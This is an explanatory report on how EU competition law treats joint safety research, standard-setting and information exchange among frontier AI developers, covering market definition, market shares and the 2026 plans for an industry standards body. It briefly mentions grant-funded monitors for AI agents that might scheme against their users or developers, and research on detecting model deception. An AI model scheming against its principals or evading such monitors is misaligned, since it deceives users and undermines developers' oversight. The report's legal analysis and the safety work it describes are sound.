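# EU competition rules on joint safety research, standard-setting and data exchange among AI developers

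## The EU prohibition on agreements between competitors, and what AI developers do together

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It is best known for its use against cartels, in which rivals fix prices or divide up customers. It also covers cooperation with more legitimate aims, such as joint research or a common technical standard, and much of EU competition law concerns when rivals may cooperate in these ways.

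These rules matter to developers of advanced AI because they want to work together on safety while selling rival products. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Several of the largest developers exchange information through an industry body, and in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind about common safety measures. Although these companies are headquartered in the United States and Britain, EU competition law can reach any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU, as Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust*. Neither the European Commission, which enforces the rules, nor the EU courts have yet ruled on safety cooperation between AI developers, so any account of how the law treats it is partly inferred from general texts and from cases about other industries.

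### How Article 101 works

Paragraph 1 of the article contains the prohibition, paragraph 2 makes prohibited agreements void, and paragraph 3 exempts agreements whose benefits are large enough.

The prohibition applies to "undertakings", or firms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), usually known as the Horizontal Guidelines, define an undertaking as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status or source of finance. A non-profit parent or a public-benefit charter therefore does not exempt an AI developer. A company and the subsidiaries it controls count as a single undertaking, so Google and Google DeepMind cannot infringe Article 101 by agreeing with each other. The prohibition also covers trade bodies, because a body through which firms of the same type coordinate their conduct on the market is an "association of undertakings",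 and its decisions count as coordination between its members.

The firms must also have coordinated in some way. An agreement exists once two firms have expressed a common will to cooperate, with or without a written contract. In a concerted practice, the firms have reached no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. This requires contact between the firms, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. For example, if a developer mentions at a safety meeting when it will release its next model, and a rival at the meeting then delays its own release, that could be a concerted practice even though neither firm promised anything.

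Coordination is unlawful only if it restricts competition and can affect trade between member states. The second requirement is easy to meet for models sold across the EU. Coordination restricts competition "by object" if it is harmful enough by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Price-fixing is the standard example, and an agreement to hold back technical development risks being treated the same way. For other coordination, the authority or claimant must show a restriction "by effect", meaning an actual or likely adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation compared with what would have happened without the agreement.

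That impact must be appreciable. In its notice on agreements of minor importance, the Commission treats an agreement between competitors as having no appreciable impact if their combined market share is 10% or less and the agreement contains no restriction by object. This probably helps start-ups more than the leading AI developers, though a firm's share depends on how the market is defined.

An agreement that does restrict competition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of paragraph 3:

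1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that the firms could do without in achieving that benefit.
4. It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The European Commission weighs the good effects of an agreement against the bad ones only under paragraph 3, where the firms carry the burden of proof. If developers defend an agreement that restricts competition on the ground that it makes the public safer, they have to show that the gain is real, that it reaches the consumers in the market concerned, and that a less restrictive arrangement would not have produced it. If they fail, the agreement is automatically void and no court will enforce it.

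Article 101 does not apply where legislation requires the conduct or leaves the firms no room to compete. This is the only exception to the analysis, and it is narrow. Encouragement from a public authority is not enough, even if the authority wants the industry to regulate itself in pursuit of a public goal.

### Who applies the rules

Until May 2004, companies that wanted an exemption had to notify the Commission of their agreement and wait for a decision. Regulation 1/2003 then abolished this system. Companies now assess their own agreements, which the Commission, national competition authorities and courts may review afterwards. The Commission can still issue informal guidance letters on novel questions, but companies don't need one to go ahead.

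Mistakes are expensive. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and injured parties can sue for damages on top. As an illustration of the second risk, Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a Commission decision that had imposed no fine at all. (The claim settled in 2025 for £200 million, so the headline figure overstates the danger somewhat.)

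The authors worry more that uncertainty alone could deter companies from cooperating, even without an investigation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes the same argument about American law and quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination existing antitrust laws permit. It is hard to say how much cooperation this uncertainty has prevented, partly because a company that would rather not share its work has a motive to blame legal risk.

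### The texts and their rank

A firm assessing its own agreement has to consult several layers of law, starting with the Treaty and the judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that interpret it. Those judgments bind the Commission and national courts.

The block exemption regulation for research and development, Regulation 2023/1066, applies paragraph 3 to a whole category of agreements. An agreement that meets the regulation's conditions is exempt, and the firms need not prove paragraph 3's four conditions one by one. EuPC's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023) explains that certain agreements between firms with limited market power can be presumed to have a net benefit. For research agreements between competitors, the limit is a combined market share of 25%. Above that limit, the agreement is not presumed illegal, but the firms lose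 the automatic exemption and must assess it individually. The regulation applies from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2035. Agreements already in force when it took effect could rely on the previous regulation, from 2010, during a transition period that ended on 30 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Block Exemptions* page.

The Horizontal Guidelines rank below both. They set out how the Commission interprets the law, and they bind the Commission in its own decisions but not the courts. Companies' lawyers will nonetheless use them most, since they are far more detailed than the Treaty. They have chapters on research and development, information exchange, standardisation and sustainability, among other subjects, but none on safety. The Commission also warns that the Guidelines are not a checklist to be applied mechanically, and that each case depends on its own facts.

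### Forms of cooperation on AI safety

Felstead lists several forms of direct collaboration between AI companies: joint testing, incident sharing, exchange of safety methods, pooling of computing power, joint development of models for use in safety evaluation, agreed pauses and standard-setting. For the purposes of EU law, they fall roughly into five groups. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from the subject of each chapter, since the Commission has not classified any of these activities.

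| Form of cooperation | What the developers do | Most relevant part of the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | Pool staff, computing power or methods to study how to make models safe | Research and development |
| Evaluation of one another's models | Give a rival access to a model so that it can look for dangerous behaviour | Research and development; information exchange |
| Common safety standards | Agree on tests, thresholds or procedures that each will follow | Standardisation |
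| Incident and threat sharing | Tell each other about failures, near misses, attacks and weaknesses | Information exchange |
| Talks about pace | Discuss slowing or pausing development, perhaps when a model crosses a danger threshold | General principles only |

AI developers already do some of this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in which they evaluated each other's models. The main permanent channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for the safe development of the most capable ("frontier") models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it, and Felstead lists Amazon and Meta as further members. It supports outside research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for member firms to share information with one another. Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public, which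 makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the arrangement under Article 101.

### The talks of September 2026

The most ambitious plan so far grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down.

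Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, quotes him asking the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had proposed a narrow exemption from American antitrust law for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and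 biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

This was an argument about American law, and neither a waiver nor the senators' bill would bind the Commission. The first response from Brussels was unenthusiastic. On 17 September the EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about the collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, was blunter, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 21 September there was a lawsuit over what the companies had agreed on, according to Euronews' *For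 once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026).

On 24 September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, its tasks would include writing rules for pre-release testing, setting out how developers report safety incidents, and accrediting independent auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided. The working group had also not decided whether the body would run tests itself or who could join.

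The White House had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further, according to 李's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. In the EU, such encouragement would not be a defence under Article 101.

### Cooperation that mixes several types

The planned authority would combine standard-setting with incident reporting and perhaps joint testing, so it may fall under more than one chapter of the Guidelines. Generally, every chapter that covers part of the cooperation is relevant. But to decide whether the cooperation restricts competition by object or by effect, the European Commission applies one chapter to the whole, the one that covers its "centre of gravity".

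That centre depends on the starting point of the cooperation and on how far the firms integrate each function they combine. The Commission's main example is joint research followed by joint production. The research chapter prevails if the firms will produce together only when the research succeeds. The production chapter prevails if they would have produced together anyway, or if they merge all of their production but only part of their research.

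None of the Commission's examples pairs research with standard-setting, so they extend to AI only by analogy. Two developers might set out to invent a test for dangerous capabilities and propose it as an industry standard only if it works. The research chapter should prevail there, because they start with research. The purpose of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is to set common standards, and any testing would serve them, so the standardisation chapter looks like the right one. The chapter on information exchange would still be relevant to the Authority's incident reports.

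The rule only determines which chapter of the Guidelines applies. It cannot widen the block exemption, whose scope depends on the definitions in Regulation 2023/1066. Developers therefore could not bring a standards body within the regulation by arguing that its work is mainly research.

### Hua and Belfield's survey

Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, published the first detailed analysis of AI cooperation under EU competition law five years before these talks. In the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, they examined fourteen forms of cooperation and explained what each one is, why it might make AI development safer, what competition concerns it raises and how companies could reduce them.

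They sorted the fourteen strategies into two groups. Companies would adopt the long-term strategies now but carry them out only when AI is far more advanced. One is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Another is the Windfall Clause, under which a developer would redistribute extraordinary profits from AI. The near-term group is meant to build trust and includes agreements between competitors, mutual monitoring, information exchange, standard-setting and mergers. Most of what AI developers do together today falls into this second group.

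Hua and Belfield concluded that none of these strategies should raise serious competition concerns if companies structure them carefully. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition. They openly assumed both that companies should obey competition law and that the cooperation ought to succeed. They concentrated on Article 101(1) and cautioned that cooperation which complies with it may still break the rules on dominant firms, mergers or state aid.

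They also wrote their survey under the 2010 block exemption and the 2011 guidelines, both since replaced. The rules on information exchange, which they covered in more than twenty pages, have changed most. According to EuPC, the Commission rewrote that chapter of its Guidelines almost entirely in 2023.

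## Relevant markets and market shares of frontier AI developers

The 10% limit for minor agreements and the 25% limit for the research block exemption both apply to shares of a "relevant market", so AI developers cannot tell whether they qualify until they know which market they are in. For frontier developers, the market definition is far from settled.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) explains how the Commission defines a market. It looks for products that put "effective and immediate" pressure on a firm, because customers would soon switch to them if the firm's terms got worse. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "market". A company that competes for revenue with firms on every continent may see itself as part of a global AI market, even if those firms' products are not substitutes for a customer in Europe.

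The Commission usually does not define the relevant market for restrictions by object, and it can leave the definition open if every plausible market would lead to the same result. The definition matters most when someone has to show a restriction by effect or calculate a market share for the block exemption.

### Substitution by customers and suppliers

A product market contains all products customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, prices and intended use. The Commission starts with the product of the firm under review and adds the alternatives customers would readily switch to.

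In theory, the test of a "small but significant non-transitory increase in price", or SSNIP, determines when to stop adding products to a candidate market. The test involves a hypothetical company that controls all the products in the candidate market and permanently raises the price of one or more of them, normally by 5% to 10%. If the increase would be profitable, the candidate is a relevant market. If it would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to other products, the market has to include those products too.

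In an invented example, proprietary models cost customers €10 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost their developers €4 to run. A monopolist over all proprietary models would earn €6 per million tokens, or €7 after a 10% price rise. The rise would therefore be profitable if the monopolist lost less than a seventh of its sales. If more than a seventh would move to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, then open-weight models belong in the same market.

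The Commission rarely has the data for such a calculation and usually uses the test only as a way of thinking about other evidence. The test can also give misleading results if prices are already far above the competitive level, since customers may then switch to products they would otherwise not consider.

The price-rise test is harder still to apply when the product is free, as many AI assistants are. A free product can still belong to a relevant market, but the Commission may consider a small, lasting decrease in quality (SSNDQ) instead of a price rise. In the *Google Android* case, it asked whether phone manufacturers, users and app developers would abandon Android app stores if these became slightly worse. The EU's General Court accepted this evidence in 2022 and did not require a precise figure for the loss of quality. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be slower answers or a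 lower daily limit on messages.

Suppliers' ability to switch production can also widen a market, but only if most of them can offer the whole range of products at short notice without significant extra costs or risks. The Commission put different grades of stainless steel in one market because manufacturers could easily switch between them, even though buyers could not use one grade in place of another. It treats cheese differently because a mozzarella producer cannot start making ricotta quickly and cheaply. AI has features of both cases. The same model can power a chatbot, a coding agent and a service for outside developers, but a good coding agent also needs specialised training and software, which not every developer has.

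### Technology markets and geographic scope

When companies sell or license a technology separately from any product, that technology and the alternatives that licensees regard as substitutes form a technology market. A method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards could be sold or licensed this way. If two developers jointly improved such a method, the existing technologies it would improve or replace would be relevant to defining the market.

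The market for the models themselves might matter too. Under its Guidelines, the European Commission considers the market for a final product when firms research a component of it only if that component is technically or economically key and at least one of the firms has market power over the final product. It is unclear whether a safety filter is a key component of a model, but it probably is if customers would refuse to buy the model without it.

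The geographic market is an area in which conditions of competition are sufficiently similar, and it can range from local to global. To define it, the Commission compares suppliers, prices, customer preferences and barriers in different places. It has defined the market for Android app stores as global excluding China, where regulation limited Google's activities. A market for AI models could plausibly have the same scope, since developers deliver them over the internet. But if developers launch their products later in Europe or offer them on different terms there, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could be a separate market.

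When the Commission defines a market by where the customers are, it counts all sales by American and Chinese developers to customers in the area and excludes local developers' exports.

### Candidate markets in AI

Four candidates seem plausible for AI developers. They are inferred from the Notice and the products on sale.

| Candidate market | Customers | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Companies that build software on a developer's model | Whether cheaper models are substitutes for the most capable ones |
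| Consumer assistants | Individuals, many of whom pay nothing | Whether search engines and specialised assistants are substitutes |
| Coding agents | Programmers and their employers | Whether a general assistant that can also write code is a substitute |
| Safety tools | AI developers and companies that use their models | Whether anyone sells the tools separately |

A developer's position can differ a lot between these markets. By April 2026, OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic in coding and enterprise sales, while Google had taken some of OpenAI's consumer share, according to Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026).

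The boundary of the frontier is also unclear. Models vary in price, speed and ability, and the Commission can treat such a range as one market or several. Customers who would never replace the best model with the cheapest might accept the second-best, and users of the second-best might accept a cheaper one. This chain of substitution could in principle place the whole range in one market, but the Commission has generally rejected that argument on the facts of past cases. It could therefore define a separate market for the most capable models, in which the leading developers would have larger shares.

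### The WhatsApp case

The Commission has given some indication of how it sees consumer assistants in a dispute with Meta over WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban competing AI assistants from WhatsApp, and from 15 January 2026 only its own remained. The Commission warned that this could block competitors from "the rapidly growing market for AI assistants" (*Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion*, 2026). Meta readmitted them in March for a fee, but the Commission's preliminary view was that the fee excluded them just as effectively, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for rival "general-purpose AI assistants" until its investigation ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

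This suggests a market for assistants separate from the market for the underlying models. The Commission considers WhatsApp a critical entry point for assistants that want to reach consumers, according to Politis' *European Commission Sends Antitrust Charges To Meta*. In remarks on the case, the European Commission (2026) named ChatGPT and Perplexity as examples of competing assistants, along with "smaller ones like Luzia or Poke", so a company apparently does not need to be a frontier developer to compete in this market. The phrase "general-purpose" may exclude narrower products, such as a shop's customer-service bot.

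All this is limited evidence of how markets would be defined in a case about safety agreements. The order is provisional and concerns the possible abuse of a dominant position, which a different article of the Treaty prohibits. The Commission is also not bound by its earlier market definitions and may define a market differently depending on the firms, the period and the type of harm.

The Commission's investigation covers the European Economic Area except Italy, Verdict reported, because Italy's competition authority had already imposed interim measures on Meta in December 2025. This exclusion divides the work between the authorities and does not mean that Italy is a separate geographic market.

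### Open-weight and in-house models

Open-weight models seem to put at least some pressure on proprietary ones. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reported that in August 2026 cost-conscious customers were increasingly turning to DeepSeek and Moonshot, Chinese companies that have released open-weight models, and that this was pushing OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. An index cited in Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* showed that prices for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July.

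Under the Notice, actual switching is good evidence of substitution, particularly if an unexpected change in supply caused it. Falling prices are weaker evidence, because they can have other causes, such as cheaper computing. The customers who switched were those who cared most about cost. A customer who needs the most capable model may see no alternative, which would support a narrower market.

The Commission usually calculates market shares from "merchant" sales, meaning sales to third parties. Under this method, if a search company runs its own model behind its search engine and sells it to nobody, that use adds nothing to its share of the market for model access. The company may still be a potential competitor in that market.

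### Actual and potential competitors

Two companies are actual competitors if they are active in the same product market and the same geographic market. A company is a potential competitor if, without the agreement, it would probably make the investments needed to enter the other's market within a short time. For the block exemption, this means no more than three years. A merely theoretical possibility is not enough. The Commission may consider:

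- whether the company firmly intends to enter, has the ability to do so and faces no insurmountable barrier (a patent is not one in itself);
- whether it has taken sufficient preparatory steps;
- whether it has real and concrete possibilities of competing there;
- the structure of the market and its economic and legal context;
- whether established firms see it as a likely entrant, since this alone can put pressure on them.

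Three years is enough time for several generations of AI models. Semafor reported in August that SpaceX and Meta had joined the leading developers, so entry is possible for companies with enough money and computing power. A company that has trained a model for its own products and has begun hiring staff to sell access to it is probably a potential competitor of every developer that sells such access. A university laboratory that tests models but lacks the means to train and sell one probably is not.

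The 25% limit applies to an agreement with a potential competitor, even though that company adds nothing to the combined share until it enters the market. Its sales in other markets do not count.

Whether two companies are competitors under the block exemption also depends on what they are researching. The market share limit applies if both supply, or could soon supply, something that the results could improve, substitute or replace. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) sets no limit for research aimed at an entirely new demand, unless the companies are already competitors in this sense. Two developers with rival chatbots might therefore not count as competitors in a project to develop something that no one sells.

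### Ways of measuring share

Companies that rely on the block exemption must use the value of their sales to calculate their market shares. They may use sales volumes only if those figures are unavailable, and other reliable information, such as research spending, only if sales volumes are unavailable too. When the Commission assesses an agreement individually, it can also look at active users, website visits or downloads, and it considers the metrics that companies use internally particularly relevant.

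An AI developer's market share depends heavily on how it is measured. Revenue gives a larger share to developers with expensive models and business customers, while user numbers give a larger share to those with popular free assistants. Counting tokens increases the share of cheap models, and of coding agents that process large amounts of text for a single customer. An open-weight developer might have many downloads and little revenue, and when customers run its models on their own machines, nobody may know how many tokens they process.

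In technology markets, the Commission calculates a licensor's market share from the sales of all products that contain its technology, including those sold by its licensees, partly because royalties can understate the technology's importance. If this method were applied to open-weight models, a developer's share would include what cloud companies earn by running its model. This is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one when the developer charges no royalty.

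Revenue figures can also depend on the accounting method. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but it was about $50 billion under the company's usual accounting. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was meant to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

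Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its annualised revenue to exceed $65 billion in 2026, and that counting only Anthropic's own share of partner sales would reduce this figure by about 6% to 10%. The table below uses these figures to calculate OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue.

| Treatment of partner sales | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the total |
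|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $50 billion | $65 billion | 43% |
| Full value for both | $70 billion | $65 billion | 52% |
| Own share only for both | $50 billion | $58.5–61 billion | 45–46% |

The headline figures in the first row give OpenAI a smaller share than either consistent method. None of these percentages is a share of a relevant market, because they cover all products worldwide and leave out every other developer. The figures are also from slightly different dates, early September for Anthropic and the end of September for OpenAI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

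The accounting treatment depends largely on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. A competition authority would probably ask similar questions, but it would not have to accept the companies' answers. It would also need to avoid counting the same sale for both the developer and the cloud company.

Another drawback of annualised revenue is that it projects recent sales over a whole year, whereas the block exemption generally requires sales from the preceding calendar year. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, according to Benzinga, so its 2025 sales would be a poor guide to its position in late 2026. If the preceding year is unrepresentative, companies must use an average of the last three years, which would be even more out of date in a market growing this quickly.

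### An example with four developers

In a hypothetical market for model access, developer A has 35% of revenue, B has 25%, C has 12% and D has 8%, and other developers share the remaining 20%. Any two of the four named developers have a combined share above the 10% limit for minor agreements. A and C together have 47%, which is also above the 25% limit for the block exemption, while C and D together have 20%, which is within it.

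C and D charge less than average, so their shares are larger if one counts tokens:

| Developer | Share of revenue | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C | 12% | 18% |
| D | 8% | 9% |
| C and D together | 20% | 27% |

C and D can use the 20% figure for the block exemption because data on sales value are available. The 27% figure could still matter in an individual assessment. The Commission accepts that sales value alone may understate the importance of firms that charge much less than their competitors and attract many customers.

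These results also depend on which models the market includes. Suppose the original market contains only proprietary models and an authority adds open-weight ones, which then account for a fifth of both revenue and tokens. All the original shares would shrink by a fifth. C and D would then have about 22% of tokens, which is below the 25% limit, while A and C would still have about 38% of revenue. A and C would exceed the limit in either market, but C and D would have to check their share in every market that an authority might plausibly choose.

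## Joint safety research that falls outside the prohibition

Developers whose combined market share is too high for the block exemption may not need it. Only an agreement that restricts competition requires an exemption, and many research agreements do not restrict it.

To find out whether an agreement restricts competition, the European Commission compares it with the competition that would have existed without it (the "counterfactual"). A joint project may remove some rivalry if two developers would each have tried to solve the problem before the other, but it removes none if neither would have studied it.

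The Commission's Guidelines describe several kinds of research cooperation that usually pass this test. Companies have little other guidance. As the law firm VBB noted in *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), there is practically no case law on research agreements, and competition authorities in the EU have opened very few investigations. VBB says this is because most such agreements are good for competition. It still advises companies to check theirs, because a partner in a later dispute could use competition law to escape a clause.

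### Partners that do not compete

Research agreements between companies that are not competitors generally do not restrict competition, provided that none of them has market power. For example, an AI developer does not compete with a cybersecurity firm that sells no models. To show this, the developer would need evidence that the firm does not sell a competing product and has no realistic plan to do so.

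The condition about market power could be a problem for the largest developers. Market power is the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level, or quality and innovation below it, for some time. A company can have it without being dominant. Suppose a developer with market power funds the only good tool for detecting attacks on AI models and requires the toolmaker to supply nobody else. The two companies do not compete, but the developer's rivals lose access to the tool.

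### Work that neither company could do alone

Companies that compete for customers may still be unable to carry out a particular research project on their own. The Commission looks for objective reasons for this inability, such as limited technical ability or a lack of money, skilled workers or technology. In its previous guidelines, the European Commission (2011) added that companies do not become potential competitors in a field merely because cooperating enables them to work in it.

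Leading AI developers will struggle to argue that they lack money, but they may lack access to each other's models, which money cannot easily buy. Researchers may need access to the internal workings of models from different developers to learn whether a method for detecting deception works on them. Each developer has such access only to its own proprietary models, so this project needs several developers.

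Useful evidence would include budgets, staffing plans and records of failed attempts, preferably from before the companies began negotiating. Even with such evidence, this argument fails if the companies could have done the same project under less restrictive terms.

### Research far from any product

The European Commission used to be more generous towards early-stage research. According to the recitals of its old block exemption, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1217/2010* (2010), research that stopped short of industrial application generally fell outside the prohibition, unless the companies agreed to do no other research in the same field. The 2011 guidelines contained a similar statement about research "far removed from the exploitation of possible results".

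The 2023 Guidelines apply this reasoning only to basic research, which the Commission defines as work done "primarily to acquire new knowledge of the underlying foundations of phenomena and observable facts". They also warn that even early research without a specific product in view can restrict competition if it is directed towards a particular use. The practical effect of this change is unclear. VBB considered the 2023 changes to the research rules relatively minor.

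A study of how neural networks come to represent concepts would probably count as basic research, but work on a filter that stops a model from helping to make biological weapons would not, because the filter has a definite use. A developer could support a claim that its project is basic research by citing the project's research questions, a plan to publish the results and the absence of any product schedule. The claim will be less convincing if the researchers report to a product team.

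An agreement on a research agenda falls outside the prohibition even more easily. In one of the Commission's examples, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum that sets out a long-term research agenda and general terms for later projects. The memorandum does not restrict competition, because it does not relate to any specific project, but the companies must assess each project separately. AI developers could presumably draw up a list of unsolved safety problems on the same basis.

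### Separate use of the results

Research agreements rarely restrict competition unless they include joint exploitation, which means that the companies license, produce or market the results together. If two developers invent a training method together but each uses it in its own models, they can still compete on price and quality. If they built the method into a monitoring service and sold that service through a joint company, they would be exploiting it jointly.

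This category is probably the most useful for frontier developers, since it does not require them to be small, short of money or far from a product. It does not cover an agreement that reduces competition in innovation, for instance because one developer drops its own project. To show that this has not happened, the developers would need a contract that leaves each free to use the results and pursue its own research, and evidence that they actually do so.

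### Commissioned research

A company can also pay a university, research institute or specialised firm to do research it previously did itself. These organisations do not normally sell products based on the results, so the company loses no competitor. The contract may even reserve the results for the company.

When several competitors commission the work together, their agreement about what to fund needs its own assessment, because they compete with one another even though the university does not compete with them. A single funder can also cause problems. In the recitals of the current regulation, the European Commission warns that a company financing several competing research projects on the same product may shut out other companies, particularly if it obtains exclusive rights to the results.

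The evidence here is mostly in the contract terms on who may use the results, whether the researchers may publish them, and whether the funders remain free to do similar work.

### Agreements of minor importance

Under the *de minimis* rule for minor agreements, competitors' combined market share must not exceed 10% in any relevant market that the agreement affects. Two developers with a combined 5% of sales of safety tools and 30% of sales of model access could not rely on the rule if their joint tool affected competition in both markets. For companies that do not compete, the limit is 15% each. The limit for competitors falls to 5% if parallel networks of agreements together restrict competition in the market.

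In its *Expedia* judgment of 2012, the Court of Justice held that an agreement with an anti-competitive object is by its nature an appreciable restriction if it may affect trade between member states, so the rule does not cover restrictions by object. Two start-ups with 1% of the market each could therefore break the law by using a research project to fix prices. The Commission does not presume that an agreement above the limit restricts competition.

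The Commission also presumes that an agreement does not appreciably affect trade between member states if the companies' combined market share is at most 5% and their combined annual EU turnover in the products concerned is at most €40 million. This presumption applies even to agreements that contain serious restrictions. It could help small makers of safety tools but not frontier developers.

*Antitrust* (2026), the Commission's timetable for policy reviews up to 2029, includes no revision of the notice on minor agreements or the horizontal rules, so these limits will probably remain for some years.

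### Clauses the research depends on

A research project that falls outside the prohibition may still need clauses that limit what the partners can do. Such a clause is also allowed, as an "ancillary restraint", if it is objectively necessary for the project and proportionate to its aims. The companies must show that the project would be impossible without the clause. The Court of Justice held in *MasterCard* (2014) that it is not enough for the project to be more difficult or less profitable without it.

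If one developer gives another access to an unreleased model for joint research, a ban on copying the model or using it to train a competing one would probably count as necessary to the project, since no developer could sensibly grant access without it. A ban on doing similar research with anyone else probably would not, because the project could go ahead without it.

The same test applies to commercially sensitive information that the partners exchange during the project. They may need to discuss how they trained the model they are studying, but they are unlikely to need its planned price or launch date. If they exchange those, the ordinary rules on information exchange apply.

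### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's grant programme shows how these categories might apply to real cooperation. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic funders support the programme, which has more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In December 2025 the Forum announced over $5 million for 11 recipients, selected from more than 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists universities, research institutes and companies. For example, the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats, and Apollo Research is building monitors for AI agents that might scheme against their users or developers.

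The Fund resembles commissioned research, though some recipients could later sell the tools they develop. The recipients do not appear to compete with the founders in selling frontier models, and the grants are too small to replace the founders' own safety research. Without the Fund, some of these projects would probably have been smaller or not have happened. This suggests that the Fund does not restrict competition, unless the founders have agreed to reduce their own research or to keep the results from others.

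The Meridian Institute originally ran the Fund as an independent administrator, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Because the Forum is an industry body made up of competitors, its members now have more reason to avoid discussing their own research plans when they choose what to fund.

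### Three hypothetical projects

**Open interpretability tools.** Two developers jointly build software that helps researchers understand what happens inside a model, then release it for free. They do not sell the tools together, and other companies can use them, so there is little risk of shutting anyone out. Some of the work may also count as basic research. The agreement should be safe if both developers can continue to build other tools and neither delays the release to gain a head start. They would still need to limit what they disclose about unreleased models.

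**An alignment method that also improves the product.** Alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend. Suppose two developers create a training method that makes models less likely to take harmful actions and also better at following complicated instructions. This is applied research that improves an existing product, and each company could probably have done it alone. Their best argument that the work falls outside the prohibition is that each will use the method separately.

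The Commission's closest example involves two makers of a vehicle component, with market shares of 15% and 20%, who combine their research to improve it. Their combined share exceeds the 25% limit for the block exemption, and the agreement reduces the number of separate research efforts. The Commission still thinks an appreciable restriction of competition is unlikely, because the two will continue to make and sell the component independently, products have short life cycles, and three other significant manufacturers have a good record of innovation. AI models also have short life cycles, but developers with a combined share of 47%, like A and C in the earlier example, would have a weaker case, especially if few others could produce a comparable method.

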